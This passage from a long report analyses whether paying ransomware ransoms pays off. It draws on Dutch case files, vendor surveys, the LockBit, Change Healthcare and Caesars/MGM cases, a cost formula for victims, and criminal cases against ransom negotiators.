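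The earlier example of 1,000 companies shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that ten of the 20 badly protected victims pay because they have no backups, and that only one of the nine well-protected victims pays. In the second year, about 18% of the payers are attacked again, compared with about 12% of the refusers. Payers are more than one and a half times as likely to become repeat victims, a bigger gap than Barracuda found, even though paying did not change any company's risk.

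Selection can also hide a real effect. Victims who hired a response firm were more likely to pay, and a response firm should help find and close the way in. That would lower the repeat rate among payers, so paying could do more harm than a simple comparison suggests. *Will the Ransom Be Paid?* (Hoevel, Veynshter and colleagues, 2024) studied 249 attacks and found that features of the attack, the organisation and its environment all influenced whether victims paid. Adjusting for backups alone would therefore not make payers and refusers comparable.

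### What a second demand costs the criminals

Criminals also have a reason to leave payers alone. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who attacks one victim after another. Each victim looks at how earlier payers fared before deciding whether to pay. If a single broken promise stops everyone from paying in future, a criminal who cares enough about future income keeps his word.

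Their model concerns the return of files, but the same reasoning applies to a second demand. Suppose a group collects €100,000 from one victim in four, an average of €25,000 per victim. Extorting another €50,000 from a victim who has already paid would bring in as much as attacking two new victims. But if word gets out and later victims stop paying, a group that expects to attack dozens more will lose more than it gained.

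This restraint fails in some conditions. In the model, a criminal gains nothing by being honest if victims can't tell one group from another and judge ransomware as a whole. If they judge him on a long record, he can cheat now and then with little damage to his reputation, which would fit the nine renewed demands after 119 Dutch payments. A group that is about to close also has no future payers to lose. ALPHV went offline in March 2024 in what the Orange researchers believe was an exit scam, in which a group shuts down and keeps its partners' money.

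Reputation also restrains only the group that made the promise. It should therefore reduce re-extortion and reinfection by that group, but not attacks by others, such as a criminal who buys the same stolen password. It may even make paying safer than refusing for a while, since the group has no comparable reason to spare victims who refuse. No Dutch payer was reinfected within a year, but reinfection was so rare among all victims that this could easily be luck.

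### A study that would settle it

A convincing test would match each payer with a refuser that was similar before the payment and follow both for two years. Researchers would match them on the state of their backups, revenue, sector, how the attackers got in, whether the attackers stole data, and whether the victim had insurance or a response firm. Victims with fully recoverable backups hardly ever pay, so most pairs would come from organisations without them. The result would apply mainly to those organisations, which are also the most tempted to pay.

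During the two years, the researchers would contact every organisation at fixed intervals instead of waiting for it to report. Investigators who did not know which victims had paid would classify each new event as a return through the same security gap, an attack by the original group through another route, or an unrelated attack. The researchers would need to count demands over data from the first attack separately, because victims who refused to pay may keep receiving threats that resemble the renewed demands made to those who paid.

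Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded. A useful check would be to compare how many attacks the two groups suffered in the years before the payment. If the payers had already suffered more, some of the later difference would reflect their higher existing risk rather than an effect of paying.

The study would have to be large. Suppose 9% of refusers are reinfected within two years, which is roughly the Dutch rate after allowing for unreported attacks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk among payers, researchers would need about 220 payers and as many refusers. To detect a risk 1.25 times as high, the ratio in Barracuda's survey, they would need about 2,800 of each. The Dutch records include 119 payers over four years. At that rate, it would take about seven years to find enough payers to detect a doubled risk, and more than 90 to detect the smaller increase.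 Several countries would have to pool their records. Mandatory reports could supply the data if they covered backups and earlier attacks as well as the payment.

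## Whether the criminals return the files and delete the data

A criminal's reputation protects a payer only if later victims hear when the criminal cheats. Word of a faulty key can spread through the response firms, but a payer who doesn't know that the group kept a copy of the stolen files can't warn anyone. Coveware also pointed out, in a 2020 report quoted by Krebs on Security (2020), that nobody can take a key back once the victim has it, but a criminal with stolen data can return for more money at any time. The firm was already advising its clients never to pay for deletion.

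### How often the key fails

In the Dutch case files, Meurs and colleagues found that three of the 119 payers (2.5%) never received a key. One was a small or medium-sized company and two were large organisations, and each time the attacker broke off contact as soon as the money arrived. Another eight payers (6.7%) got a key that came late, only partly worked or didn't work at first. Some keys unlocked only certain types of file, and others restored the files but left the computers unable to start. The service company that paid about €300,000 after two hours of negotiation waited two more days for a working key, and its systems were down for nine days in all.

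Attackers' concern for their reputation helped one victim get the keys it had paid for. A manufacturer whose backups the attackers had deleted paid about €22,000 in 2020 and received only one of three keys. It told the attackers that news of the missing keys would damage their reputation, and they sent the other two without asking for more money.

Of the 119 payers, 11 (9%) had trouble with the decryption key. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 5% to 16%. The researchers think their counts are too low because victims don't always report what happened after they paid. Even so, at least 99 of the 119 had no recorded trouble with the key and no renewed demand.

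In Cybereason's 2024 survey, only 47% of payers got their data and services back uncorrupted, while in Proofpoint's 2026 survey only 2% of payers never regained access. These figures can both be true because they measure different outcomes. Encryption can damage files in use at the time, and a genuine key won't repair them. A company that recovered most of its files but lost a database would count as a success in Proofpoint's survey and a failure in Cybereason's. Proofpoint's 2% is close to the Dutch 2.5%, although the two figures come from different countries, years and methods.

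Decryption keys have probably become more reliable. Cartwright and Cartwright cited a 2018 survey in which payers recovered their data about half the time, and Li and Liao (2021), in *Game Theory of Data-selling Ransomware*, cited a figure of about 60% for 2019. The questions differed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Paying a well-known group doesn't guarantee a working key. When the UK's National Crime Agency took over the systems of LockBit, then one of the biggest ransomware groups, it found many cases where the group's decryption software had failed, according to The Hacker News' *Russian Hacker Dmitry Khoroshev* (2024).

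### Why a criminal might keep a copy

Cartwright and Cartwright's model includes a small cost for keeping a promise, such as the hours a criminal spends guiding a victim through decryption. If nobody will trust him again after one broken promise, he should keep his word when

δ > c / (q(r − c) + c)

Here r is the ransom, q is the share of victims who pay, c is the cost of keeping the promise, and δ is how much the criminal values income from the next victim relative to the same income now. Suppose the ransom is €100,000, one victim in four pays, and helping a payer costs €1,000. The threshold for δ is then about 0.04, so handing over the key makes sense for all but the most short-sighted criminals.

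The same formula can describe deletion if c is the value the criminal loses by destroying the data. If a buyer would pay €10,000 for the data, the threshold rises to about 0.31. A group that plans to stay in business would still easily exceed it.

But the formula assumes that every later victim learns of the broken promise, which is less likely when a criminal fails to delete data than when he fails to hand over a key. For a criminal with a δ of 0.9, the future income from a reputation for keeping promises is worth about €202,500 in this example. Selling the copy for €10,000 is therefore profitable if the chance of exposure is below about 5%. The chance could well be that low, since a buyer of stolen data has no reason to advertise where it came from.

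A second demand to the same victim immediately reveals that the criminal broke his promise to delete the data, whereas a quiet sale of the data may never be discovered. This suggests that established groups will often keep copies but seldom use them to demand a second payment. Second demands should come mostly from people with no reputation to protect, such as a cheated affiliate or a group about to close.

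Li and Liao modelled a criminal's choice between selling stolen data and keeping it private. In their model, a victim will pay up to the value of its locked files times the chance of getting them back, plus the damage from a leak times the chance the criminal keeps the data private. Suppose the files are worth €60,000 to a company and a leak would cost it €40,000. If the criminal returns files 90% of the time and keeps data private half the time, the company will pay up to €74,000 (€54,000 + €20,000).

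If the criminal uses the data only as a threat, he does best by always keeping his promise to delete it, because a leak after payment earns him nothing and lowers later ransoms. If he can sell the data, he earns more by selling it whenever the sale brings in more than the promise adds to the ransom. Li and Liao simulated 30 victims facing a ransom of 50 units, with the value of each victim's files and the damage from a leak drawn at random between 0 and 100. The results below are for a criminal who returns the files half the time.

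| Chance that he sells a payer's data | Victims who pay | Income from ransoms | Income from data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21 | 997.5 | 47 | 1,044.5 |
| 40% | 17 | 807.5 | 542.2 | 1,349.7 |
| 80% | 3 | 142.5 | 1,000.8 | 1,143.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1,018 | 1,018 |

In this simulation, the most profitable criminal sells the data of about four in ten victims who pay. This figure depends on two doubtful assumptions, so it isn't an estimate of what real groups do. The first is that the data's market price equals the damage a leak would do to the victim. Real data is usually worth far less than that to a buyer, so selling it is less attractive. The second is that victims know how often the criminal has sold payers' data. Most real victims don't, so cheating is safer than in the model.

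### Paying for data that nobody took

Some victims may even pay for the deletion of data that the criminals never stole. In *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2023) examined 452 attacks from an earlier version of the Dutch records. In about half of them, they could not tell whether any data had been stolen, even with hindsight.

The researchers treat the problem as a signalling game, in which the criminal knows whether he has the data and the victim has to judge from what he shows. The most a victim should pay is V + αT − L, where V is the extra cost of recovering without a key, T is the damage from a leak, α is the probability that the criminal has the data, and L is the legal and other cost of paying. If V is €100,000, T is €200,000 and L is €20,000, a victim that is certain of the theft should pay up to €280,000, and one that thinks it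 50% likely should pay up to €180,000. A criminal who stole nothing therefore gains by claiming to have the data, as long as the claim costs little to make. With realistic values in the model, they expect criminals to claim theft whether or not it happened.

They also describe six negotiations. In four of them, the criminals offered no evidence beyond the threat in the ransom note, and none of the victims was convinced. Two of the four paid anyway because their backups were inadequate. The fifth victim had backups, but it saw a list of stolen files that included customer data and paid only to prevent publication. The sixth also saw a list, but it decided that the files weren't important and refused to pay, and the criminals published them. Credible proof of theft can lose the criminals a ransom, because it lets the victim judge how much harm a leak would do.

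In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs and colleagues found that victims paid larger ransoms when data was stolen, 5.5 times as large according to the abstract and 4.4 times according to the introduction. Victims presumably paid part of that difference for the criminals' promise to delete the data.

### What a proof of deletion proves

A victim who pays for deletion usually receives purported proof. Karakurt, a group that specialised in data theft, sent screen recordings of the deletions or a log of them, according to Proteus-Cyber's *Karakurt Data Extortion Group report*. Sometimes it let the victim log in to a storage server and delete the files. Even then, the victim learns only that one copy is gone. Coveware found in 2020 that many groups were faking the evidence, according to ITPro's *Ransomware gangs pretend to delete stolen data to extort victims twice*.

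The best-documented recent case involves Kairos, a group that steals data and does not seem to encrypt anything. *U.S. Government Agency Paid $1M to Data Extortion Group Kairos* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a study by Ransom-ISAC, an organisation that tracks ransomware. Ransom-ISAC had a leaked transcript of the negotiation and traced the payment. The victim called itself a small county with limited resources. Kairos claimed to have about 1.6 million of the county's files and asked for $3 million. It pointed to a folder marked "prosecutors office" and warned that a leak would help criminals escape prosecution. The county offered $100,000, then $255,000, then $430,000. It paid $1 million on 13 June 2025, after Kairos set a deadline.

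In return, Kairos sent a 238-megabyte text file listing file names. The list shows that Kairos once had the files, but the group could have kept a second copy on another server. Ransom-ISAC concluded that the proof was "not technically verifiable". SecurityWeek's *County Government Reportedly Paid $1 Million to Cyber Extortion Group* reports that the list also covered only part of the data. Neither account mentions a later leak or a second demand.

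The victim appears to be Union County, Ohio, although the county has not confirmed it. Union County notified 45,487 people that thieves had taken records including Social Security numbers and fingerprints. Fabian Wosar of the security company Emsisoft told Krebs on Security that victims often give in to such demands to keep a breach secret. If Union County was the victim, its $1 million payment did not keep the breach secret, and at most it kept the files out of circulation.

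A group can also reveal a secret through carelessness. The blogger Dissent (2025) reports in *Akira doesn't keep its promises to victims* that a New Jersey business paid Akira $200,000 after asking repeatedly for assurances that everything would stay confidential. Akira had left its negotiation server unsecured, so a writer for the site SuspectFile could read the whole conversation, as well as one with a German business that paid $800,000.

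### What the police found on LockBit's servers

Outsiders can check a deletion promise when police seize the criminals' machines. In February 2024, the NCA and its partners took control of LockBit's systems and found data belonging to victims who had paid, the news site The Record reported. LockBit's ransom notes had argued that victims could trust the group because nobody would pay it again if it failed to delete their data, but that argument works only if people can find out whether the data was deleted.

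In May 2024, the National Crime Agency reported in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data once a ransom was paid". In October, the agency added in *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024) that even the affiliates had not known this. An affiliate could therefore promise deletion in good faith while the group kept the files, so a negotiator's past experience with a particular affiliate reveals little about whether the data is gone.

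After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, gave the hospital a free decryptor, and announced that it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The hospital could test the decryptor, but nobody outside LockBit could check the expulsion. The National Crime Agency later found that the affiliate had stayed in the programme until the police operation, built another 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

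LockBit's size may have made it easier for its affiliates to break their promises to victims. The Hacker News reports that 119 affiliates had negotiated with victims. They all used the LockBit name, so each would have suffered only a small part of the damage to its reputation from a broken promise.

The NCA's evidence is the strongest against the criminals' promise to delete data, because it comes from their own machines and doesn't depend on a victim noticing anything. But it covers only one group, and "routinely" allows for some real deletions. The agency's statements also don't include how many payers' files it found.

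### Payers whose data came back

Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processes medical claims for a large part of the American health system. In February 2024, an affiliate of the ALPHV group encrypted its systems and stole patient data. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told the US Senate that he had decided to pay the ransom, which was $22 million in bitcoin. In early March, someone claiming to be the affiliate wrote on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept the whole sum and that he still had the data. ALPHV then shut down.

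In April, a newer group called RansomHub claimed to have the data, published samples and demanded money. Vectra AI's *Double extortion ransomware explained* cites the case as proof that a second extortion can expose data even after a payment of that size. RansomHub later removed Change Healthcare from its site. Groups usually remove victims who pay, so some observers concluded that UnitedHealth had paid again, but UnitedHealth has never confirmed a second payment. The group that received the first payment was about to close and had not paid its partner, so neither had much reputational reason to keep the promise.

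The second well-known case is PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for schools across North America. An intruder stole data from it in December 2024. The company paid and received a video that supposedly showed the files being deleted. In May 2025, several school districts received extortion demands. PowerSchool said the data samples matched the data stolen in December, so there had been no new break-in.

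The districts had paid nobody, so these were first demands. A 19-year-old student in Massachusetts pleaded guilty in 2025 to extorting the company, though it is unclear who sent the later demands. Someone working alone or with a few friends has no name that future victims would recognise, and so loses little by breaking a promise.

The software company Klue itself made a deal to have its customers' data deleted, but a second group also had the data, according to Paubox's *Third of ransom payers face second extortion demand*. The deal gave that group no reason to hold back.

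In all three cases, the later threat seems to have come from outside the deal or from people with little reputation to lose. In none of them did an established group return to a payer under its own name with data it had promised to delete. The theory predicts this pattern, but three cases are far too few to confirm it.

### Berlin's refusal

Refusing to pay has drawbacks too, and they are often easier to see. Thieves took data from the network of the state of Berlin between 7 and 12 August 2026. Two ministries lost email and internet access when the state cut them off from the wider network, and some district offices could not process applications for housing benefits. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Berlin says it won’t pay ransom after hackers steal government data* that the governing mayor, Kai Wegner, announced that the state would not pay.

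The Rhysida group claimed the attack and said it had 5.79 terabytes of data, including 46,500 contracts, passwords and classified information. Officials had not confirmed the amount or contents. Rhysida offered the data at auction with a starting price of 30 bitcoin, about $2.3 million, and set a countdown of roughly seven days. The data appeared online in September, the month of the state's parliamentary election.

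The auction resembles the data sale that Li and Liao described as hypothetical in 2021, but the asking price does not show that anyone bought the files. A buyer who paid millions for exclusive use of them would not want them published, so their appearance online suggests that no such buyer came forward. If so, the damage to Berlin from a leak was probably much larger than anything Rhysida could have earned by selling the data. Criminals have the most reason to honour a deletion promise in that situation.

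Paying might have kept Berlin's data offline, at least for a while. A group that makes its money from threats needs to carry them out against prominent victims who refuse to pay, and it has a similar interest in sparing those who pay. But Berlin would have had only the criminals' promise. Even if it had paid, the state would have had to investigate what the thieves had taken, warn the people affected and replace any passwords the criminals had seen.

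Criminals don't always publish the data of victims who refuse to pay, either. Police officers told Meurs and colleagues that criminals sometimes publish only large organisations' data, to build a reputation for attacking prominent victims. In the six Dutch negotiations, three victims refused to pay, and the criminals published data from only one. The other two had doubted that the criminals had taken any data, and may have been right.

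### How often criminals use the copies

None of these cases shows how often criminals use the data they have kept. The data on LockBit's servers shows that copies survived payment, but the group may never have used them. The Change Healthcare and PowerSchool cases became public because someone used a copy openly. Victims who paid and never heard from the criminals again have no reason to announce it, so public cases make the use of kept data look more common than it is.

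Other evidence has the opposite bias. None of the nine renewed demands in the Dutch files concerned undeleted data, but those records stop at the start of 2023, and a copy can be used years later. They also miss any misuse the victim didn't notice. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke The Gentlemen* describes leaked chats from a group called The Gentlemen, which used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey. The group then told the Turkish company that the consultancy was the source of the break-in and encouraged it to consider suing. It is unclear whether the consultancy had paid, but if it had, it could truthfully have told a survey that it never faced a second demand.

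The NCA is better placed than most to measure this because it has LockBit's negotiation chats, the bitcoin addresses linked to payments and the stolen data. It could list the payers whose files the group kept and ask each of them about later demands, leaks or fraud involving those files. The result would apply only to LockBit and would miss untraced sales of the data.

Without such a figure, a victim has to guess how much difference payment makes. The promise is worth the damage a leak would do, multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a leak. Suppose a leak would cost a company €200,000 and refusing to pay means a 90% chance of one. If paying would lower that chance to 10%, the promise is worth €160,000. If paying would lower it only to 70%, the promise is worth €40,000. Judging by the cases, the lower value is more plausible when the attacker is unknown, has fallen out with a partner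 or looks ready to shut down. A company with working backups doesn't need the key, so the ransom buys it only a lower chance of a leak.

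## Total costs for those who pay and those who refuse

Testing the claim that organisations that pay a ransom spend more than those that refuse requires complete costs for both groups, but few organisations publish them. Surveys and company accounts mostly cover the costs that an IT department or a finance director can see soon after the attack.

Total cost means everything an organisation loses because of an attack over a stated period, such as two years. It consists of the ransom, system restoration, business lost during the outage, legal and notification costs, harm from the publication of stolen data, and later attacks resulting from the first. Insurance may shift some of this cost to the insurer, but it does not reduce the total.

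The ransom can be a small share of an attack's total cost. UnitedHealth paid $22 million, a fraction of what the Change Healthcare attack cost it. A payment is worthwhile only if it reduces other costs by more than its own amount. The table shows which costs a payment could reduce and which ones Sophos includes in its survey of recovery costs, the best-known of its kind.

| Cost | What paying can change | In Sophos' recovery cost? |
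|---|---|---|
| Ransom | Adds it | No |
| Restoration | Lowers it if a key works faster than the alternatives | Yes |
| Lost business | Lowers it if the outage ends sooner | Yes |
| Legal and notification costs | Very little | Not named in the question |
| Harm from publication | Lowers it if the criminals keep the data private | Not named in the question |
| Later attacks | Adds possible re-extortion; the effect on reinfection is unknown | No |

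### The Sophos surveys

In its 2026 survey, Sophos asked 2,158 victims to estimate the cost of recovering from their most significant attack, including downtime, staff time, devices, networks and lost opportunity but excluding any ransom. The mean estimate was $1,700,200. Victims who paid a ransom bore that cost as well.

Sophos calls $1.7 million the "typical recovery bill", but the median was $375,000. A tenth of the victims spent more than $5 million. If each victim spent the midpoint of its Sophos cost band, that tenth accounted for about half of all spending. A medium-sized company that budgets for $1.7 million is preparing for a much more expensive attack than most victims suffer.

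The median ransom was $769,000 among the 530 payers who gave an amount. It was $50,000 for organisations with revenue under $50 million and $5.7 million for those with revenue above $5 billion, so few victims paid close to the overall median.

The sum of the two headline figures, about $2.5 million, is not the average payer's total cost, because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and they describe different groups. The recovery cost covers all the victims, including the 41% who stopped the attack before the criminals could encrypt anything. The ransom figure covers only victims who lost access to their files and then paid.

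In 2023, Sophos reported a median recovery cost, excluding any ransom, of $750,000 for victims who paid and $375,000 for those who used backups. If paying caused that gap, a payer would spend twice as much on recovery, plus the ransom. The 2026 report does not give separate recovery costs for the two groups.

A simpler explanation is a selection effect through backups. An organisation without them faces an expensive recovery whether or not it pays. In Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Enterprise 2025* (2025), 42% of the 72 large companies that paid more than the original demand cited failed or malfunctioning backups as a reason. Poor backups can therefore raise both the ransom and the recovery cost.

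Payers and backup users also overlap. In the 2026 survey, 48% of victims with encrypted files paid and got data back, 66% used backups, and 2% recovered nothing. At least 16% of these victims, or a third of the payers, therefore did both. Some may have paid, received a key that opened only part of the network, and rebuilt the rest themselves. Their recovery costs would look high in any comparison, although the payment may not have raised them.

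A fairer test would compare only payers and refusers who had no working backups. Such refusers exist, since 30% of the companies with encrypted files in the survey of large companies recovered data by some means other than a ransom or backups, though some of them will have paid as well. Sophos does not report recovery costs for those who didn't pay.

Individual cases show that refusing can be more expensive than paying for an organisation without backups. The Dutch company that refused to pay €10,000 per server spent roughly two to three times the sum demanded on recovery. Paying might have been cheaper, but only if the attacker, who had just broken his word once, had then handed over a working key and stopped asking for money. Even with a key, the company would still have had to pay a lot to clean its systems.

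### Caesars and MGM

The securities filings of Caesars and MGM support a much weaker comparison than the natural experiment people often cite, with Caesars as the payer and MGM as the refuser. Both casino companies were attacked within weeks of each other in 2023.

Caesars Entertainment's *Form 8-K* (2023), a notice to investors filed on 14 September, reported that an intruder had tricked an outside IT support firm and copied the company's loyalty programme database, which held driver's licence and Social Security numbers for many members. Caesars' hotels, casinos and gaming apps kept running. The company wrote that it had "taken steps" to have the stolen data deleted but could not guarantee the result.

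Caesars' filing does not mention a ransom. According to Axios' *Caesars Entertainment is latest casino chain to confirm it was hit by a cyberattack* (2023), Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal had reported a payment of millions the day before. Fortune (2023) quoted an analyst who found it plausible that the criminals had asked for $30 million and that Caesars might have paid $15 million.

MGM Resorts (2023) told investors in October that the attack cost its resorts about $100 million in September earnings, before interest, tax, rent and similar items. It also spent less than $10 million on consultants, lawyers and other advisers. MGM shut down its systems to protect customer data. Guests had trouble booking through its website and apps, and occupancy fell to 88%, from 93% a year earlier.

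The gap between Caesars' $15 million and MGM's $110 million overstates what paying could have saved. Caesars reported no outage, so there is no sign that its payment shortened one. MGM lost part of its $100 million in the first days, while its systems were down and before any deal could have produced a working key, so paying could have saved only some of the rest.

The two totals also count different things. The $15 million for Caesars is a press estimate of the ransom alone. Caesars wrote that it had not yet determined its full costs, which would include the investigation, notices to customers and credit monitoring for every loyalty member. MGM's figure is mostly lost business, and the attack's share of that loss is hard to isolate. Hotel Management Network reports that revenue at MGM's Las Vegas Strip resorts fell 8% that quarter, mainly because of the attack and the sale of The Mirage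 casino.

MGM's filing doesn't mention a demand or a refusal either. Both companies expected insurance to help with their losses, and MGM thought its policy would cover them in full. A victim that expects insurance to cover its losses has less reason to care which choice is cheaper in total.

### The most a victim should pay

A victim can't observe both outcomes, but it can estimate them. Suppose it expects recovery, including lost business, to cost F if it refuses and P if it pays. The chance that criminals publish its data is f if it refuses and p if it pays, and publication would do harm H. After paying, there is a chance s of a further demand of size D, and R is the ransom. The expected costs are then:

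- Refusing: F + fH
- Paying: R + P + pH + sD

Paying is cheaper only when

R < (F − P) + (f − p)H − sD

The ransom should therefore be no more than the saving on recovery, plus the harm avoided by making publication less likely, minus the expected cost of re-extortion. Meurs and colleagues give a similar limit for a victim who can't tell whether the data is gone, but they assume that paying prevents the leak. Under the rule here, the victim has to judge how much paying lowers the chance of a leak.

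Suppose a company faces data-only extortion, and publication of the data would do $2 million of harm. Recovery costs the same whether or not the company pays, so the first term is zero. The company puts the chance of publication at 80% if it refuses and 30% if it pays. It also expects an 8% chance of a further $300,000 demand, close to the rate of renewed demands in the Dutch files. Paying is worth at most 0.5 × $2,000,000 − 0.08 × $300,000 = $976,000.

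If the chance of publication after paying is 70% instead of 30%, the limit falls to $176,000. At 79%, the victim gains almost nothing by paying.

Whether attackers keep their promise to delete the data matters far more here than the risk of a second demand. Each ten-point change in the chance of publication moves the limit by $200,000. Raising the chance of a further demand from 8% to 37%, the rate in Proofpoint's survey, lowers the limit by only $87,000. Yet victims hear most about the share of payers who face another demand, and nobody has measured the chance of publication.

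The chance of publication after a refusal is almost as uncertain. The extortion group ShinyHunters ran a site with entries for nearly 100 organisations in 2026. *Feds Suspect Ransom Negotiator Ran ShinyHunters Extortion Site* (Krebs, 2026) reports that victims who would not negotiate within seven days could expect all their stolen data to be published. But in the six Dutch negotiations, the criminals published data from only one of the three victims who refused. The company in the example could pay up to $1,376,000 if publication after refusing were certain, but only about $43,000 if the chance were one in three.

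The first term matters when the criminals have encrypted files. Suppose a food distributor without backups expects recovery to cost $1.5 million if it refuses to pay and $900,000 if it pays and gets a working key. It assumes a 9% chance that the key is useless. This is pessimistic, because 9% is the share of Dutch payers who had any trouble with a key. If it pays, its expected recovery cost is 0.91 × $900,000 + 0.09 × $1,500,000 = $954,000, a saving of $546,000. Subtracting $24,000 for a possible second demand leaves $522,000, the most it should pay.

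If the same distributor had usable backups and could recover for $1 million without a key, the limit would be about $67,000. Most of the key's value comes from having no other way to recover.

The last term assumes that the victim would pay the second demand. If the victim would refuse, the demand adds only the risk that the criminals then publish the data, a risk that p already includes. Adding the full $300,000 would count it twice.

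The rule also leaves out the risk of reinfection, because nobody has shown that paying changes it. A cautious victim could include it anyway. If paying caused the entire seven-point gap between payers and refusers in Barracuda's survey, and a new attack cost the Sophos mean of $1.7 million, the limit would fall by a further $119,000. That would make little difference to a company prepared to pay $976,000, but it would cut the $176,000 limit by about two-thirds.

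All of these figures are upper limits, and a victim should try to settle well below them. They count only the victim's own costs, leaving out harm to later victims and harm from publication to customers or patients who never sue. A clinic whose patients would suffer most from a leak could follow the rule and still undervalue their privacy. If an insurer reimburses the ransom but not the damage to the company's reputation, the company may gain from paying more than the limit.

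### Costs that remain after payment

Victims can easily overestimate H by including the whole cost of a data breach. Many legal duties, including some that Caesars faced, arise because criminals took the data, whether or not they publish it.

Three weeks after announcing its steps to have the data deleted, Caesars had to write to state authorities. Its lawyer told Maryland's attorney general in *Notice of Data Security Incident* (Kim, 2023) that the stolen database held personal information on about 881,819 residents of that state alone. The company was starting to notify the people affected and offer them two years of credit monitoring and identity protection. It could not treat the data as safe because, as its notice to customers repeated, it couldn't guarantee deletion.

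MGM also promised its customers individual notices and free credit monitoring. The company that supposedly refused to pay therefore took on much the same kinds of expense here as the one that supposedly paid.

A company has costs like these whether or not it pays, so they cancel out of the comparison. Suppose $1.2 million of the $2 million in the data-only example is for lawyers, investigators, notices and credit monitoring, which the company needs either way, and only $800,000 depends on publication. The limit then falls from $976,000 to $376,000 with a 30% chance of publication after paying, and from $176,000 to $56,000 with a 70% chance.

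Publication can still increase the legal bill. People have a stronger claim once their records appear online, and a regulator may receive more complaints. A victim should count that increase in H, but not a fine for weak security that it would face either way.

### Advisers with interests of their own

Few victims can estimate these costs without help, and some of the people who offer it benefit from a particular estimate. In 2026, American prosecutors brought or concluded several cases against people who had offered this help.

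The case that has ended in a conviction concerns Angelo Martino, a negotiator at an American incident response firm. The Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced to Prison* reports that the ALPHV group, also known as BlackCat, paid him for confidential information about five clients' negotiating positions. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the information included the clients' insurance limits, and that neither the clients nor his employer knew he was sharing it. He also joined two other security professionals in using the group's software to attack other victims, one of which paid about $1.2 million.

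Martino, a ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims, was sentenced in July to 70 months in prison. Officials put the victims' losses at over $75 million (Holt, 2026, *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*).

The payment rule shows why such information is valuable to criminals. A company willing to pay up to $976,000 might settle for $400,000 if the criminals don't know its limit. If they do, they can hold out for nearly all of it, and the leak costs the company up to $576,000. An insurance limit is almost as useful to them, because it shows how much the victim can pay with little of its own money.

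In another case, still unproven, the FBI arrested Edward Dubrovsky, a Canadian negotiator, in October as part of its investigation of ShinyHunters. Prosecutors charged him with extortion and with threatening to disclose stolen data. Krebs reports that investigators also suspect at least one executive at an American consulting firm of helping to run the group's extortion site, though that person has not been charged. One source told Krebs that the executives often knew about new victims before the victims did. Dubrovsky had recently published a book recommending that victims always engage with the hackers.

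Advice not to pay can also hide a conflict of interest. RansomwareHelp, a Florida company, urged victims on its website not to pay and claimed it could decrypt their files with its own technology. In November, the Department of Justice's *Colombian National Indicted in Scheme to Defraud Victims of Ransomware Attacks* (2026) announced charges against a co-founder, Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar. Prosecutors allege that he had no such technology, secretly paid the criminals for keys, and charged customers more than he had paid.

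The FBI tested this in June by posing as both the victim and the ransomware group. Krebs (2026), in *CTO of ‘RansomwareHelp’ Indicted for Wire Fraud*, gives the figures from the indictment:

- The fake group asked for 0.2 bitcoin, then about $13,000.
- Palacio allegedly quoted the fake victim $13,260 for decryption, on top of a $2,750 diagnostic fee.
- He then bargained the group down to about $6,000 and kept the rest of the $16,010.

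In 2024, RansomwareHelp quoted a real customer, a small accounting firm, $438,880 to recover from a LockBit attack. The firm consulted Paul Ihme, a security adviser, who found that somebody had already been negotiating with LockBit for days. The only remaining copy of the ransom note was in a backup, and Ihme believes that RansomwareHelp had deleted the others to keep the client out of the negotiation. LockBit threatened to add $100,000 to its price for each day of delay. The accounting firm hired a more established negotiator and settled for half of RansomwareHelp's quote.

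These are criminal cases, and nobody knows how common such conduct is. Honest advisers can have milder conflicts of interest. A firm that charges by the hour earns more from a long rebuild, while one that charges for negotiating earns nothing if the victim refuses to talk. Advice that goes against the adviser's own interest deserves more trust. For example, Coveware handles negotiations but warns against paying attackers to delete stolen data.

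A victim can protect itself to some extent by keeping its own copy of the ransom note, reading the negotiation as it happens, and agreeing on a negotiation fee that doesn't depend on the ransom. It can also withhold its insurance limit from anyone who doesn't need to know it. In Martino's case, though, the negotiator presumably needed to know roughly what the client could afford.

Secret payments also distort the comparison between payers and refusers. A RansomwareHelp customer who believed the company's account would honestly report in a survey that it had refused to pay and had recovered its files by technical means. The survey would then count a payer as a refuser, and the hidden ransom and markup as recovery costs.

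## Whether fewer payments lead to fewer attacks

Paying a ransom can save the victim money but cost others more. The food distributor without backups would save money by paying any ransom below $522,000, so if it settled for $400,000, it would come out $122,000 ahead. Suppose the criminals then spent a tenth of that ransom on two new attacks at $20,000 each. If each new victim spent the Sophos median of $375,000 on recovery, the two would lose $750,000 in total, about six times what the distributor saved.

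Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each member of a group does best by choosing something that harms the group as a whole. Suppose criminals attack 10,000 organisations a year, 2,000 of them pay, and extortion stops being worthwhile once fewer than 500 do. If one organisation refuses, 1,999 still pay, so extortion remains worthwhile and the refuser bears the whole loss. Attacks stop only if more than 1,500 payers refuse, and the organisations that kept paying are then as safe as those that refused. Appeals to public spirit are therefore unlikely to be enough. The case for forbidding payment depends on whether such a threshold exists and how far the current payment rate is above it.

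### The attacker's break-even rate

A criminal who only wants money will keep attacking as long as

payment rate × average ransom > cost per attempt

An attempt here means an attack that gets as far as a ransom demand. Its cost covers the access the criminals bought, their time, a share of their failed break-ins, and whatever they would want in return for the risk of arrest. Dividing by the ransom gives the break-even payment rate:

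break-even payment rate = cost per attempt ÷ average ransom

If each attempt costs an attacker $20,000 and the ransom is $400,000, the attacker breaks even when 5% of victims pay, because one ransom covers the cost of 20 attempts.

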